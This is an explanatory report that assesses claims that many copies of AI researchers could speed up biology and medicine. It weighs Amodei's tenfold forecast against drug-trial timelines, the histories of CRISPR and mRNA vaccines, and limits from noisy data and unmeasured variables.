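# Whether AI can speed up biology and medicine by multiplying the number of skilled researchers

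## The claim and how a speed-up in biology would be measured

An AI model is software, so a company that has trained one can run many copies at once. Current models can work as agents. Given a research task, a copy can read the papers, write the analysis code and propose the next experiment. In this report, an AI researcher is one running copy that works this way. Niko McCarty writes in *Levers for Biological Progress* that the United States has more than 500,000 human life-science researchers. A large data centre might one day run several million AI researchers. Experts disagree about whether biology and medicine would then move much faster.

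Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known case that multiplying skilled researchers with AI would speed up biology and medicine in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that AI would let these fields make as much progress in 5 to 10 years as human biologists would make on their own in 50 to 100. He wrote that this "compressed 21st century" might include preventing or treating nearly all infectious disease, cutting cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, preventing Alzheimer's disease, and doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years. He calls his figures guesses. The 5 to 10 years start only once "powerful AI" exists, which in 2024 he thought could happen as early as 2026. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he put it a year or two away if current trends held.

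Shorter versions of the forecast have circulated since. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reported in September that Amodei expected AI to help cure most diseases within five to ten years. In November Anthropic began marketing its shares with a video in which he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called that impossible. Drug company executives and doctors objected that AI cannot bypass trials and approvals, according to *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* (Shrivastav). The video's timeline was not new, since the essay had already imagined its whole list complete in 7 to 12 years, which means 2031 to 2036. But in the essay Amodei also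 expected some rare cancers to persist and thought that existing Alzheimer's damage might be very hard to reverse, and the video left out much of this hedging. He had a financial interest in the claim on both occasions, and a more direct one in November. The 2024 essay is the version with enough detail to test.

### Powerful AI and its limits

The forecast depends heavily on how capable the AI is assumed to be. Amodei defines powerful AI as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology. It can use whatever a person working remotely can use, and it can work alone on one task for hours, days or weeks. It can direct experiments by controlling laboratory equipment or telling people what to do, though it has no body. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and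 the copies can work separately or together. Amodei summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He repeated the definition in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

To judge how much such a system would help, Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. The marginal return to labour or capital is the extra output from adding a little more of one input while the others stay fixed. An air force with plenty of pilots and no spare planes gains nothing by hiring another pilot, because planes are its bottleneck, the input whose shortage limits output. The marginal return to intelligence is how much faster a task gets done when more or better thinking goes into it and nothing else changes. This return may be enormous for a mathematical proof, but it is close to zero for a dish of cells that needs three days to grow.

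Amodei names five factors that limit what intelligence can do:

- Speed of the outside world: cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the last.
- Need for data: particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them, and greater intelligence would not obviously change that.
- Intrinsic complexity: some systems are so unpredictable or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could forecast them only slightly further ahead than people can now.
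- Constraints from humans: laws, clinical trial rules and people's reluctance to change their habits slow down things that would work technically.
- Physical laws: nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum of energy, however clever the designer.

In biology he expects the main bottlenecks to be speed, data and complexity, with human constraints added once trials begin. Though he is the best-known advocate of a speed-up, he dismisses the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in days, and he is "very skeptical" that a century of progress could fit into a single year. By June 2026 he was warning that a drug candidate typically spends 7 to 8 years in the regulatory pipeline and that, without reform, AI would "jam or overload" it.

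In his reply to the essay, McCarty says that Amodei seems to agree with him about the main obstacles in the laboratory, but he still concludes that the speed of experiments is probably the greatest bottleneck in biological research. The two disagree about how much these obstacles would limit progress, and for how long, once millions of capable researchers were working to get around them. Amodei thinks the limits would be severe at first and then ease, for instance as researchers found ways to learn from cells in a dish what now takes a live animal. His argument for a gain of about tenfold depends on his belief that a small number of inventive people make most of the important discoveries.

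### From an idea to a treatment

A new drug usually starts with the hypothesis that a molecule in the body, called the target, drives a disease, and that blocking or boosting it would help. Researchers first test this in vitro (in cells or molecules in a dish), often by perturbation (deliberately changing something, such as switching off a gene, to see what happens). They then look for a compound that acts on the target, improve it, and test it in vivo (in living animals) to learn what doses are safe. Next, the company asks a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, for permission to test the compound in people. Researchers mainly test safety in phase I trials, look for signs that the drug works in phase II, and try to prove a benefit in a larger group in phase III. The regulator then reviews the evidence.

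*Drug Development* (Sertkaya and Berger, 2024), a report for the US health department, estimates how long each stage lasts and what share of candidates get through it. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) covers 10,954 programmes from 2014 to 2023, counting each drug separately for each disease. In the table, the 2014–23 column is from Citeline and the other figures are from Sertkaya and Berger.

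| Stage | Average length (months) | Patients per trial | Share that pass | Share that pass, 2014–23 | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-clinical work (target, compound, cells, animals) | 31.2 | none | 68% | no figure | Thinking and waiting, mixed |
| Phase I | 27.8 | 51 | 60.2% | 47.3% | Mostly waiting |
| Phase II | 34.0 | 235 | 35.9% | 28.0% | Mostly waiting |
| Phase III | 38.0 | 630 | 65.5% | 55.0% | Mostly waiting |
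| FDA review | 16.2 | none | 88.3% | 91.8% | Mostly reading, questions and replies |

By Sertkaya and Berger's figures, 8.5% of drug candidates that enter non-clinical work reach the market. Of those that enter phase I, 12.5% reach the market by their figures and 6.7% by Citeline's. In both datasets, candidates are least likely to succeed in phase II. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a reason: phase I chiefly tests whether the molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, while phase II tests the biological idea behind it.

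Drug failure rates have also been high for decades. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, collected published figures going back to 1963 and found that between 80% and 91% of drugs entering phase I failed throughout that period. They attributed 77% of failures to biology, meaning that the drug was unsafe, did not work, or did not reach the right place in the body in the right amount. Several of them belong to groups that oppose animal testing, and the paper argues for replacing it, so its explanation of the failures deserves more caution than its failure rates.

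The stages overlap, since a company may start phase II about 17 months after phase I begins. Allowing for this, Sertkaya and Berger's averages come to a little under ten years from the start of non-clinical work to approval, including more than seven years for trials and review. IQVIA, a company that runs clinical trials and sells data about them, gives a longer figure in *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026), with a median of 10 years in 2025 for trials and review alone. Its figure is probably longer partly because it counts idle time between trials, whereas Sertkaya and Berger assume that one phase runs into the next.

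If AI cut the non-clinical stage to nothing, a patient would still wait seven years or more for the drug. But this calculation starts from a particular compound and leaves out the earlier basic research, which may have gone on for decades and is where Amodei expects much of the gain.

### Thinking and waiting

Researchers spend most of their time thinking when they choose a hypothesis, design a compound on a computer, plan a trial, analyse the results and write them up, but mostly wait when they grow cells, raise animals, and find and follow patients. According to McCarty, copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, which almost every experiment in molecular biology requires, takes up to a week, and human cells divide about once a day. Alzheimer's develops over decades. Enrolling patients in clinical trials took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, according to Brian O'Dwyer,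 an IQVIA executive, in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026).

The division is rough, because some of the waiting is for people to make decisions. O'Dwyer attributes the "white space" between trials to late decisions and unprepared teams, and the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that these gaps grew by three months in 2025. AI researchers might well shorten them. Researchers can also find ways to speed up the biology itself. Laboratories usually copy DNA inside the bacterium *E. coli*, which divides about every 20 minutes. McCarty points to a salt-marsh bacterium, *Vibrio natriegens*, that doubles every 9.4 minutes, and estimates that a host growing twice as fast could shorten an experiment by a day or two.

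Other time savings are real but small relative to the total. Constantin reported that Anthropic's founders told investors its AI can cut the writing of clinical trial reports "from months to minutes". Even if that held for every trial, enrolment would still take 16 months.

### More researchers, faster researchers, better researchers

AI could multiply the number of researchers, their speed or their skill. Amodei's definition includes all three, so it is easy to attribute the effect of one to another. An invented example can separate their effects. A project needs ten rounds of experiments, and each round takes one week of thinking and three weeks of waiting for cells to grow. The work is serial, meaning that no round can start until the previous one has finished, so the project takes 40 weeks.

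Researchers who think 100 times faster would shorten the project to about 30 weeks, and thinking even faster would not take it below that. Adding more researchers of the same quality would hardly shorten it, but they could run a thousand such projects in parallel if there were laboratories for them. Researchers skilled enough to find the answer in five rounds would finish in 20 weeks at ordinary human speed.

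The 40 weeks are the project's latency, the time from start to finish. Throughput is the number of projects that finish in a year. Extra researchers mainly raise throughput, while speed and skill reduce latency, and skill can do so even where waiting takes up most of the time. Amodei relies on this difference. He grants that experiments have a latency and that researchers must repeat them some minimum number of times, which is why he predicts a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one, but he thinks researchers can also do a great deal of work in parallel. A century of discoveries might fit into ten years if most of them do not depend on one another, but far fewer will fit if each depends on the one before.

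The supply of trial volunteers limits how many drugs can be tested in parallel. Sertkaya and Berger estimate that companies run an average of 2.66 phase III trials for each new drug application, which at 630 patients per trial comes to nearly 1,700 people. Ten times as many candidates of today's quality would need ten times as many volunteers, and enrolment is already getting slower. Amodei argues that AI would produce drugs with larger effects, which smaller trials can test. His argument relies on AI being more skilled, not just on adding more researchers. Doubling the share of candidates that succeed would double the number of approved drugs without any extra trials.

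### What would count as a speed-up

"Fifty years of progress" is not something anyone can measure directly. The possible outcomes form a ladder, and a claim about AI in biology usually concerns one rung of it:

1. Reports written: papers, analyses and research plans.
2. Leads: proposed explanations or drug candidates that no experiment has yet confirmed.
3. Findings confirmed in vitro.
4. Findings confirmed in vivo, in animals or people.
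5. Approved treatments.
6. Better health: fewer deaths, less illness, longer lives.

The lower rungs are quick and easy to count, and AI researchers can add to them almost without limit. But a gain there may not lead to a gain on the next rung. Ten times as many leads will produce no extra confirmed findings if laboratories can test only as many as before, or if the additional leads are mostly wrong. On the higher rungs, much depends on predictive validity, which is how closely the result of a laboratory or animal test tracks what happens in patients. A compound can work well in mice and do nothing for people. Even a gain in early human trials may not last. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reported that AI-enabled programmes at small companies passed phase I 75% of the time, well above their peers, but did no better than them in phase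 II.

The top two rungs have baselines. Companies launched 79 new drugs worldwide in 2025, and the IQVIA Institute expects 70 to 80 a year over the next five years, based on the drugs now in late-stage trials and on past success rates. However, launches are a crude measure of health, since the average cancer drug extends survival by only a few months, as Amodei himself says.

Death rates come closer to what people care about. Amodei says cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for the last few decades. Another fifty years at that pace would cut them by 64%, and a hundred years by 87%. A tenfold speed-up would mean a fall of about 18% a year, which would be obvious in the cancer statistics. Progress on ageing would be harder to measure. Amodei concedes that researchers might double the human lifespan within the 5 to 10 years and not yet be able to tell.

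## The case that more skilled minds would bring faster discovery

Amodei's tenfold figure rests on a view of how biology advances, which comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Biology gets roughly one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring living systems or intervening in them, and together these discoveries "arguably" drive more than half of its progress.
2. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people several times, which suggests skill and not a lucky search.
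3. Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier if someone had seen the possibility, or if other scientists had supported the people who did.
4. Successful projects often start small, or as afterthoughts that few people thought promising, so ingenuity matters more than money.
5. Many of the discoveries, "perhaps most", do not depend on one another, so researchers can pursue them at the same time.
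6. Therefore, many more talented and creative researchers could raise the rate of major discoveries tenfold or more, and most other progress in biology and medicine would follow.

His examples include CRISPR gene editing, advanced microscopes, cheap genome sequencing, optogenetics (making a neuron fire by shining a light on it), mRNA vaccines, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take immune cells out of a patient and reprogram them to attack cancer.

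Amodei gives no data for the first premise, though an essay from Markov Bio also stresses the role of experimental tools in the history of biomedical research. The claim that other progress would follow matters because a tenfold speedup overall requires the ordinary work that turns a discovery into knowledge and treatments to speed up too. If major discoveries supplied half of all progress and only they came ten times faster, biology as a whole would move about five and a half times faster.

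The conclusion is also about researchers' skill, not just their number. Amodei thinks hundreds of major discoveries could be made "if scientists were smarter and better at making connections" between things biologists already know. Even a million average researchers might not make these discoveries.

### Why a "virtual biologist", and why tenfold

Many biologists doubt that AI can do much for their field because they think of it as a way to analyse data. Mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists have brought their methods to biology for 30 years without transforming it, as Amodei concedes. Better analysis cannot recover information that was never measured, and Amodei, who has worked on measuring proteins, says that even very large protein datasets are noisy and leave out a lot, such as which type of cell a protein came from and where in the cell it was.

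He answers that AI would be a "virtual biologist" that would choose and direct experiments, much as a professor directs graduate students, and invent new ways to measure things. His argument depends on this because the discoveries in his first premise matter precisely when they produce data that nobody could collect before. He offers AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as a proof of principle, though he calls it a narrow tool in a narrow domain.

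Progress could speed up more than tenfold. Amodei is open to the idea, which he admits may sound absurd, that AI could deliver 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, or 100 to 200 times today's rate. He doubts it could deliver a century of progress in one year because so much would have to work the first time, including animal experiments and the design of new microscopes and laboratories. Five to ten years would allow "a few tries", even if each new drug takes about a year from start to finish. He bases that one-year figure on the COVID vaccines, which were approved in nine months, and on the larger effects he expects from AI-designed drugs.

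### CRISPR from 1987 to 2013

CRISPR is Amodei's main example of a discovery that came late. He writes that scientists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it for gene editing.

Bacteria keep short pieces of DNA from viruses that have attacked them, storing these "spacers" between copies of a repeated sequence. The cell copies the spacers into RNA, which guides a protein called Cas9 to any matching DNA, and Cas9 cuts it. Researchers who supply their own guide RNA can make Cas9 cut a gene of their choice. When the cell repairs the cut, it often disables the gene, and researchers can also supply a new sequence for the cell to insert.

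The dates below come from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *A Tool for Genome Editing* (2020), which explains that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and from the geneticist Eric Lander's *The Heroes of CRISPR* (2016). Lander led the Broad Institute, which was fighting the University of California over CRISPR patents when his article appeared. His judgements about credit need caution, but the dates when papers were submitted to journals are easier to check.

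| Year | Step | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | A Japanese group reports strange repeats in *E. coli* | Sequencing a gene close by |
| 1993–2002 | Francisco Mojica in Spain, and later others, find similar repeats in many microbes, with a family of "cas" genes beside them | More microbial genomes |
| 2003 | Mojica matches spacers to viruses and infers an immune system (published 2005) | Larger sequence databases |
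| 2007 | Researchers at the food company Danisco and their partners prove the immune role | The 2005 hypothesis, and years of work on viruses that infect dairy bacteria |
| 2008 | Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer show that the system attacks DNA, and propose using it to edit genes | A bacterium with a spacer that matched a known gene |
| 2011 | Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jörg Vogel and colleagues report a second RNA, called tracrRNA, that the system needs | A new generation of sequencing machines |
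| 2012 | Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna, and separately Virginijus Siksnys, program Cas9 to cut chosen DNA in vitro | Knowledge of the parts, and purified protein |
| 2013 | Feng Zhang's and George Church's groups edit genes in human cells | Adapting bacterial parts to human cells |

Biologists thought of using CRISPR for gene editing soon after they discovered its immune role, so a failure to think of it does not explain the full 25 years. Marraffini and Sontheimer published the idea in 2008, three years after the first papers on the immune role and one year after that role was proved. They also applied for a patent, but abandoned the application because they had too little experimental evidence.

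The longest delay was from 1987 to 2003, while nobody knew what the repeats were for, and missing data explains much of it. Mojica had already compared spacers with the public databases and found nothing. In August 2003 he tried again, copying each spacer by hand from a word processor into a search program. By then the databases had grown, and a spacer from an *E. coli* strain he had recently sequenced matched a virus that the strain could resist. Within a week he had checked 4,500 spacers. Only 88 resembled any known sequence, and two-thirds of those matched viruses or plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria pass to one another. The review *CRISPR/Cas-Mediated Genome Engineering in Plants* also attributes the long mystery to a lack of sequence data.

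More researchers might still have saved some of those 16 years. Mojica's university had hardly any start-up money or laboratory space for him, and even after 2005 only a handful of groups in the world studied CRISPR. An AI researcher could have repeated his search every time the databases grew. How much time this would have saved depends on when the matching virus sequences first became available. Part of the work also involved making the kind of connection Amodei has in mind. The historian of biology Michel Morange describes in *What history tells us XXXVII. CRISPR-Cas* how Mojica's group drew on observations scattered through older papers to show that bacteria with a virus's spacers resisted that virus.

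The discovery was not published for another 18 months. *Nature* rejected Mojica's paper without sending it to reviewers, and three more journals turned it down. One told him that it was not interesting enough and another asked for more experimental proof, he recalled in Technology Networks' *Francis Mojica*. Four journals also rejected a French group's paper with the same idea. Morange adds that two of the three groups that published in 2005 were really working on classifying and comparing microbes, and that their applied projects kept them from changing direction quickly. Smarter authors alone would not have prevented this delay, because the editors also had to recognize a good idea.

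After 2005, experiments took up most of the time. Charpentier's software had flagged the stretch of DNA that encodes tracrRNA, but she could not follow it up until she met Vogel, who was using the new machines to list all the RNA in a microbe. Her team had guessed that the guide RNA and Cas9 would be enough to cut DNA, but when she and Doudna mixed the two, they did not cut it until tracrRNA was added. The need for tracrRNA is a good example of a fact that, in Amodei's phrase, "can't be deduced logically".

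The last steps overlapped, though. Zhang first heard of CRISPR in February 2011. Within days he had read everything published about it, and by April he had produced a weak effect in human cells, more than a year before Charpentier and Doudna published. He then spent a year improving it.

Biologists could edit genes before CRISPR. By 2005 a company had corrected a disease mutation in human cells using zinc-finger nucleases, proteins engineered to cut a particular DNA sequence. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences says these proteins were not widely used because they were difficult to design, make and check. Much better protein designers might have made them practical without anyone explaining the bacterial repeats. This possibility supports Amodei's case more than the CRISPR story does, because it suggests that skilled researchers can sometimes reach a goal without the discovery that seemed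 necessary.

### mRNA vaccines

Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries a gene's instructions to the part of the cell that makes proteins. An mRNA vaccine gets a person's cells to make a piece of a virus, so that the immune system learns to recognize the virus. Amodei says the technology was delayed for years because its inventor lacked support from other scientists.

The history of mRNA vaccines offers some evidence that more skilled researchers would speed up discovery. In *Developing mRNA for therapy*, the biochemist Katalin Karikó (2025) recounts that scientists discovered mRNA in 1961 and by 1984 could make mRNA for any protein they wanted. A 1990 paper showed that muscle would make a protein from either injected DNA or injected mRNA. According to *A Comparison of Plasmid DNA and mRNA as Vaccine Technologies*, researchers then focused mostly on DNA, probably because they worried that mRNA was unstable.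 Most companies working on mRNA vaccines put their money elsewhere during the 1990s.

But the worries had a basis. The companies left because stable mRNA in fatty particles cost too much to make, according to *mRNA-Based Personalized Cancer Vaccines*. The molecule also caused inflammation. Karikó and her colleagues found that they could avoid this by replacing one of RNA's four building blocks with a close relative, pseudouridine, and she shared a Nobel Prize in 2023 for the work. Better fatty particles for carrying mRNA into cells arrived in the mid-2000s, according to *Self-Amplifying RNA*. Karikó credits the progress to hundreds of scientists.

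More good researchers could have tackled these chemistry problems in the 1990s, when few people were trying. That makes mRNA a better example for Amodei than CRISPR, where researchers had to wait for sequences that did not yet exist. More effort would not have removed all the waiting, since each candidate still needed tests in animals and then in people. Researchers made the first mRNA flu vaccine for mice in 1993, and *RNA therapy* dates the first reported trial results for mRNA vaccines in patients, who had skin cancer, to 2008.

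### Skill, luck and resources

Some people do make several major discoveries. Zhang worked on two of the tools on Amodei's list, optogenetics and CRISPR. He helped develop optogenetics as a doctoral student, with Karl Deisseroth and Edward Boyden. Later, with Church and others, he adapted a bacterial protein for switching and editing genes, and then he turned to CRISPR.

This could show skill, but Zhang also trained in one leading laboratory and went on to work at Harvard and MIT. An early success brings money, good students and invitations to the right meetings, which make a second success more likely. Separating skill from resources would require comparing equally able researchers with very different support, which Amodei's examples do not do. The difference matters a great deal for the forecast because copying a model reproduces its skill but does not supply laboratories or experienced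 technicians.

CRISPR also involved many people with no record of such discoveries. Lander counts about a dozen main contributors, among them a specialist in sauerkraut bacteria and a geneticist at the French defence ministry. Several times, rival groups reached the same result at almost the same time. Three groups published the idea that CRISPR is an immune system in 2005. Siksnys submitted his paper on programming Cas9 two months before Charpentier and Doudna submitted theirs, but one journal rejected it and another published it more than two months after theirs. Zhang's and Church's papers on editing human cells appeared together. If any one of these teams had not existed, the result would probably still have come within months. By that stage, a shortage of exceptional people was not holding back progress. Amodei could fairly reply that such people were scarce in the 1990s, when almost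 nobody was working on the problem.

Survivorship bias weakens the premise about small projects. People write histories of the neglected projects that worked and forget most of those that failed. Suppose 1,000 neglected projects lead to three major discoveries and 20 well-funded ones lead to two. Most of the discoveries come from neglected projects, even though a well-funded project is more than 30 times as likely to succeed. AI researchers could still make long shots worthwhile by lowering their cost, but only if they are also cheap to test.

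Small projects can also rely on expensive ones. Mojica needed only a computer in 2003 because other laboratories had spent years filling the databases he searched. Genome sequencing is on Amodei's own list of major discoveries, and the first human genome cost about $3 billion. But Morange thinks large programmes held back the early CRISPR groups by making it harder for them to change direction.

The premise that discoveries are independent is more convincing over ten years than over a hundred. Researchers today can work on cell therapies, microscopes and gene editing at the same time. But CRISPR depended on sequencing. Sequenced genomes revealed what the repeats did, and researchers later used sequencing machines to find tracrRNA. Sequencing depended on knowing what DNA is, and James Watson and Francis Crick did not publish its structure until 1953, so no number of geniuses could have started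 on CRISPR in 1912. At a rate of one major discovery a year, Amodei's forecast amounts to 50 to 100 discoveries, and some of the later ones will probably depend on earlier ones.

### More researchers without the usual costs

In *A golden age of science is coming*, published in October, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) makes a related argument. While Amodei mainly asks what exceptional researchers could find, Smith asks why societies cannot simply produce more of them, and he thinks AI removes three obstacles to doing so.

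One argument is that the supply of human researchers is limited. Universities can train more scientists, but only so many people have the talent, and low birth rates will make such people scarcer. If AI can work as an autonomous researcher, a society can add researchers by building more chips and data centres.

Adding researchers also tends to lower their average ability, because the most able people usually enter the profession first, so a profession that grows tenfold has to accept weaker candidates. Smith cites an estimate by the economists Ekerdt and Wu that this has already lowered the average ability of American researchers by more than a third. Adding copies of an AI model does not have this effect, because each copy is as capable as the first.

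The third obstacle is the "burden of knowledge". As a field accumulates results, each new scientist has to learn more before adding anything, and by the time they catch up, their ideas may no longer be fresh. Human scientists take decades to train, while AI can take in a whole literature quickly and show human researchers where the open questions are. Smith adds that AI can switch topics more easily than people. The two groups that kept classifying microbes after 2005 are an example of how slow switching can hold research back.

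Smith says that even if huge numbers of AI researchers cannot solve one problem faster together, they can work on many different problems in parallel. He also expects a feedback loop in which discoveries make economies richer and the added wealth pays for more research. He acknowledges that AI may eventually meet diminishing returns, and calls the early scientific results from AI companies "very minor, preliminary efforts".

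His case is strong on the supply of researchers, but it starts from the claim that scientists are the most important input into science, which is the point in dispute for biology. A better-read colleague would not have helped Mojica, who was searching by hand for a match that was not yet in the databases. Laboratories today also may not be short of ideas. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses as AI made other parts of their work easier. Better researchers might shrink the backlog by picking out the few hypotheses worth testing, but researchers who only produced more hypotheses would add to it.

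Another weakness is that a million copies of one model may all be equally good and still share the same blind spots. By contrast, several groups came to CRISPR separately, through work on salt-loving microbes, plague samples and yoghurt cultures. Operators could give the copies different instructions, tools and data, but it is not known whether this would produce as much variety as a million people with different careers.

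### The objection that Amodei is too cautious

Some people who expect faster AI progress think Amodei claims too little. They ask why AI should stay near the level of the best human scientists for 5 to 10 years after reaching it. Such systems could help design successors that might be far more capable, faster and more numerous than the ones in his forecast.

Amodei thinks AI will probably be used to build better AI. But he expects this to matter less than people imagine, because extra intelligence helps less once other factors limit progress.

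Amodei's critics answer that nobody can be confident these bottlenecks are fixed. They argue that AI could put far more thought into getting around each obstacle than humanity has ever put into any subject. Capable robots might run experiments at least ten times faster than people following instructions. Amodei's own first premise, that the most important discoveries are tools that remove limits on research, supports their argument, because much better inventors might remove the limits he relies on for his tenfold figure.

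This objection is hard to test, because nobody has seen such a system work on biology. Faster robots would help most where manual work causes the delay, and least where researchers have to wait for cells or diseases to develop. To avoid that wait, AI would have to learn the same things another way, for example from a quick measurement that reliably predicts a slow outcome. Researchers would have to check such a measurement against the slow outcome at least once, although for some diseases they could use existing records.

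Amodei is also cautious partly for social reasons. He says in a footnote that some readers will find his forecast tame, but he thinks tame is good because the pace he describes is probably close to the fastest that people can absorb "without extreme turbulence".

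## The case that complexity and missing data are the limit

Amodei counts missing data and intrinsic complexity among the limits on his forecast, but he expects inventive researchers to find ways around them. Many people who work in biology expect the limits to hold. They think nobody knows the rules of a living body well enough to calculate what it will do, so biologists have to observe it. A million AI researchers might quickly draw every conclusion that the existing observations allow, but they would then have to wait for new measurements.

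An August 2026 article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, makes this case by comparing biology with meteorology. Forecasters have equations that describe the atmosphere, but biologists cannot yet list everything a body contains. Even AlphaFold learned from protein structures that people had spent decades measuring. Jacob Kimmel, who co-founded and runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that progress will depend less on how much intelligence is available than on "our ability to go out and gather the most useful observations".

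This argument usually combines four claims, and extra intelligence would help with some much more than with others:

1. The existing data are noisy and confounded.
2. Nobody has measured the variables that decide the outcome.
3. There are more possible combinations of genes, drugs and cell types than anyone could test.
4. Some outcomes are unpredictable in principle.

### Noisy and confounded data

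The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, quoted in Transformer, wrote that we have "piles and piles of data" but that nobody knows how to clean and categorize it, or even whether anyone can. The Transformer writer, who trained in neuroscience less than a decade ago, learned to record surgical measurements in a paper notebook. A column in Chemistry World similarly complains that the search for drug targets has no data as well ordered as the data that made protein prediction possible. Lowe told the podcast The Chain that he likes AI and only sounds negative next to "the outer fringes of the hype".

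Noise is random error. Confounding means that something else varies along with the cause a researcher is studying. Amodei himself complains about the "10,000 confounding things" around any biological effect. McCarty quotes an example from Sam Rodriques, whose London laboratory took six months to discover that one project kept failing because a chemical was leaching out of a rubber gasket and interfering with an enzyme.

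More intelligence could help a good deal with existing records. AI researchers could read millions of old files, convert them to one format, spot mislabelled samples and correct for any recorded confounder. But suppose a laboratory measured all its cancer samples in March and all its healthy samples in April, and a technician recalibrated the machine in between. Any difference between the groups could come from the cancer or from the machine, and no analysis of the existing data can separate the two. A clever analyst would notice the problem, but would need to have some of the samples measured again, which is possible only if the laboratory kept them.

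It is uncertain how much useful data the archives still hold. Owl Posting's *Wet-lab innovations will lead the AI revolution in biology* argues that AI developers have nearly used up the large public collections of protein structures, genomes and RNA profiles, so the next big advance has to start with new laboratory methods. The author works at a company built on such a method, and concedes that repairing and combining old datasets might also produce large gains. The argument does not cover the disorganised data Lowe describes, some of which cheap AI labour might make usable for the first time.

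### Why thinking cannot replace an intervention

Even perfectly clean data may not show what causes a disease. Suppose two genes, A and B, are both unusually active in diseased cells, and cells with more A activity also have more B activity. This could be because A activates B, B activates A, or a third gene, C, activates both.

The three stories can fit the data equally well. Let A, B and C be the activity of each gene, measured in standard deviations from its average. In the first story, B equals 0.8 times A plus random noise. In the second, A equals 0.8 times B plus noise. In the third, A and B each equal about 0.89 times C plus noise. If the noise follows a bell curve and has the right size, all three stories give a correlation of 0.8 between A and B, and a plot of A against B across cells looks the same. Measuring a billion more cells would make the estimate of the correlation more precise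 but wouldn't show which story is right.

Switching the genes off does separate them:

| True story | Result of switching off A | Result of switching off B |
|---|---|---|
| A drives B | B falls | A stays the same |
| B drives A | B stays the same | A falls |
| C drives both | B stays the same | A stays the same |

If B falls when a researcher switches off A, only the first story can be right. If B stays the same, the researcher must also switch off B to choose between the other two. A drug that blocks A to lower B would work only if the first story is right.

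An AI researcher might sometimes be able to use natural genetic variation in place of an experiment. Some people are born with a weakened version of a given gene, and the science blog Nintil describes this variation as the world's greatest clinical trial. Searching medical records for such cases takes only reasoning and access to the records. But the analysis still relies on an intervention, and natural variation does not provide one for every gene, cell type and age.

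### The mouse-brain atlas

*Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq* (Shi, Korshunova and colleagues, 2026) reports the switching-off experiment on 1,947 genes, nearly all related to human disease. The researchers injected 74 young mice, bred to make the cutting protein Cas9, with a mixture of viruses carrying guide RNAs. They used four guides for each gene and another 800 as controls. They kept the dose low so that few cells would receive more than one guide.

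Three to four weeks later they removed the brains and isolated the nuclei of neurons that a virus had reached, about 1.6% of the total. They read which guide each nucleus carried and how active its genes were, producing an atlas of 7.7 million nuclei. Each brain had held many small experiments at once, with control cells in the same animal.

Two of the genes, *Grin2a* and *Grin2b*, show what the interventions added. Both encode parts of the same receptor, which neurons use to detect the signalling chemical glutamate. Variants of *Grin2a* are mainly associated with schizophrenia, and variants of *Grin2b* with autism and other disorders that begin early in life. Neuroscientists had long attributed this difference to timing, because *Grin2b* is most active early in development and *Grin2a* becomes the more active of the two after birth. But when Shi and colleagues switched off each gene in the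 same type of neuron at the same age, the activity of many affected genes changed in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.52. They write that nobody could have learned this from normal mice alone. The result does not yet explain either disease, because they measured only RNA and at only one age.

Shi and colleagues also improved the atlas through careful thinking, without a new experiment. Switching off certain genes seemed to disturb known risk genes for developmental disorders especially often. They compared these risk genes with 1,000 random sets of other genes that were about equally active, and many of the random sets scored just as high. Much of the apparent link arose because changes are easier to detect in very active genes. AI researchers could run checks like this on every published dataset.

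### Variables that nobody measured

A very large dataset can still lack the variable that matters. When Shi and colleagues switched off genes associated with Alzheimer's disease, almost nothing changed. They had expected this, because their atlas consists mainly of neurons, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal support cells, probably play a large part in the disease. The mice were also only about six weeks old. Luo Lab's *A Tale of Two Subunits*, a commentary from a Stanford neuroscience group, suggests repeating the experiment in other cell types and in ageing animals. Until somebody does, an AI researcher searching the atlas for the cause of Alzheimer's would be working mostly with neurons from young mice.

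Biologists sometimes do not know that a variable exists. According to McCarty, nobody had seen glycoRNAs, which are RNA molecules with sugars attached, until a few years ago because the standard methods for studying RNA filtered them out. *Drug Discovery AI Has A Ground Truth Problem* (Hudson, 2026) quotes Dave Ricks, the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, as guessing that "we might know 10% to 15% of human biology", though it is hard to know what that is a percentage of.

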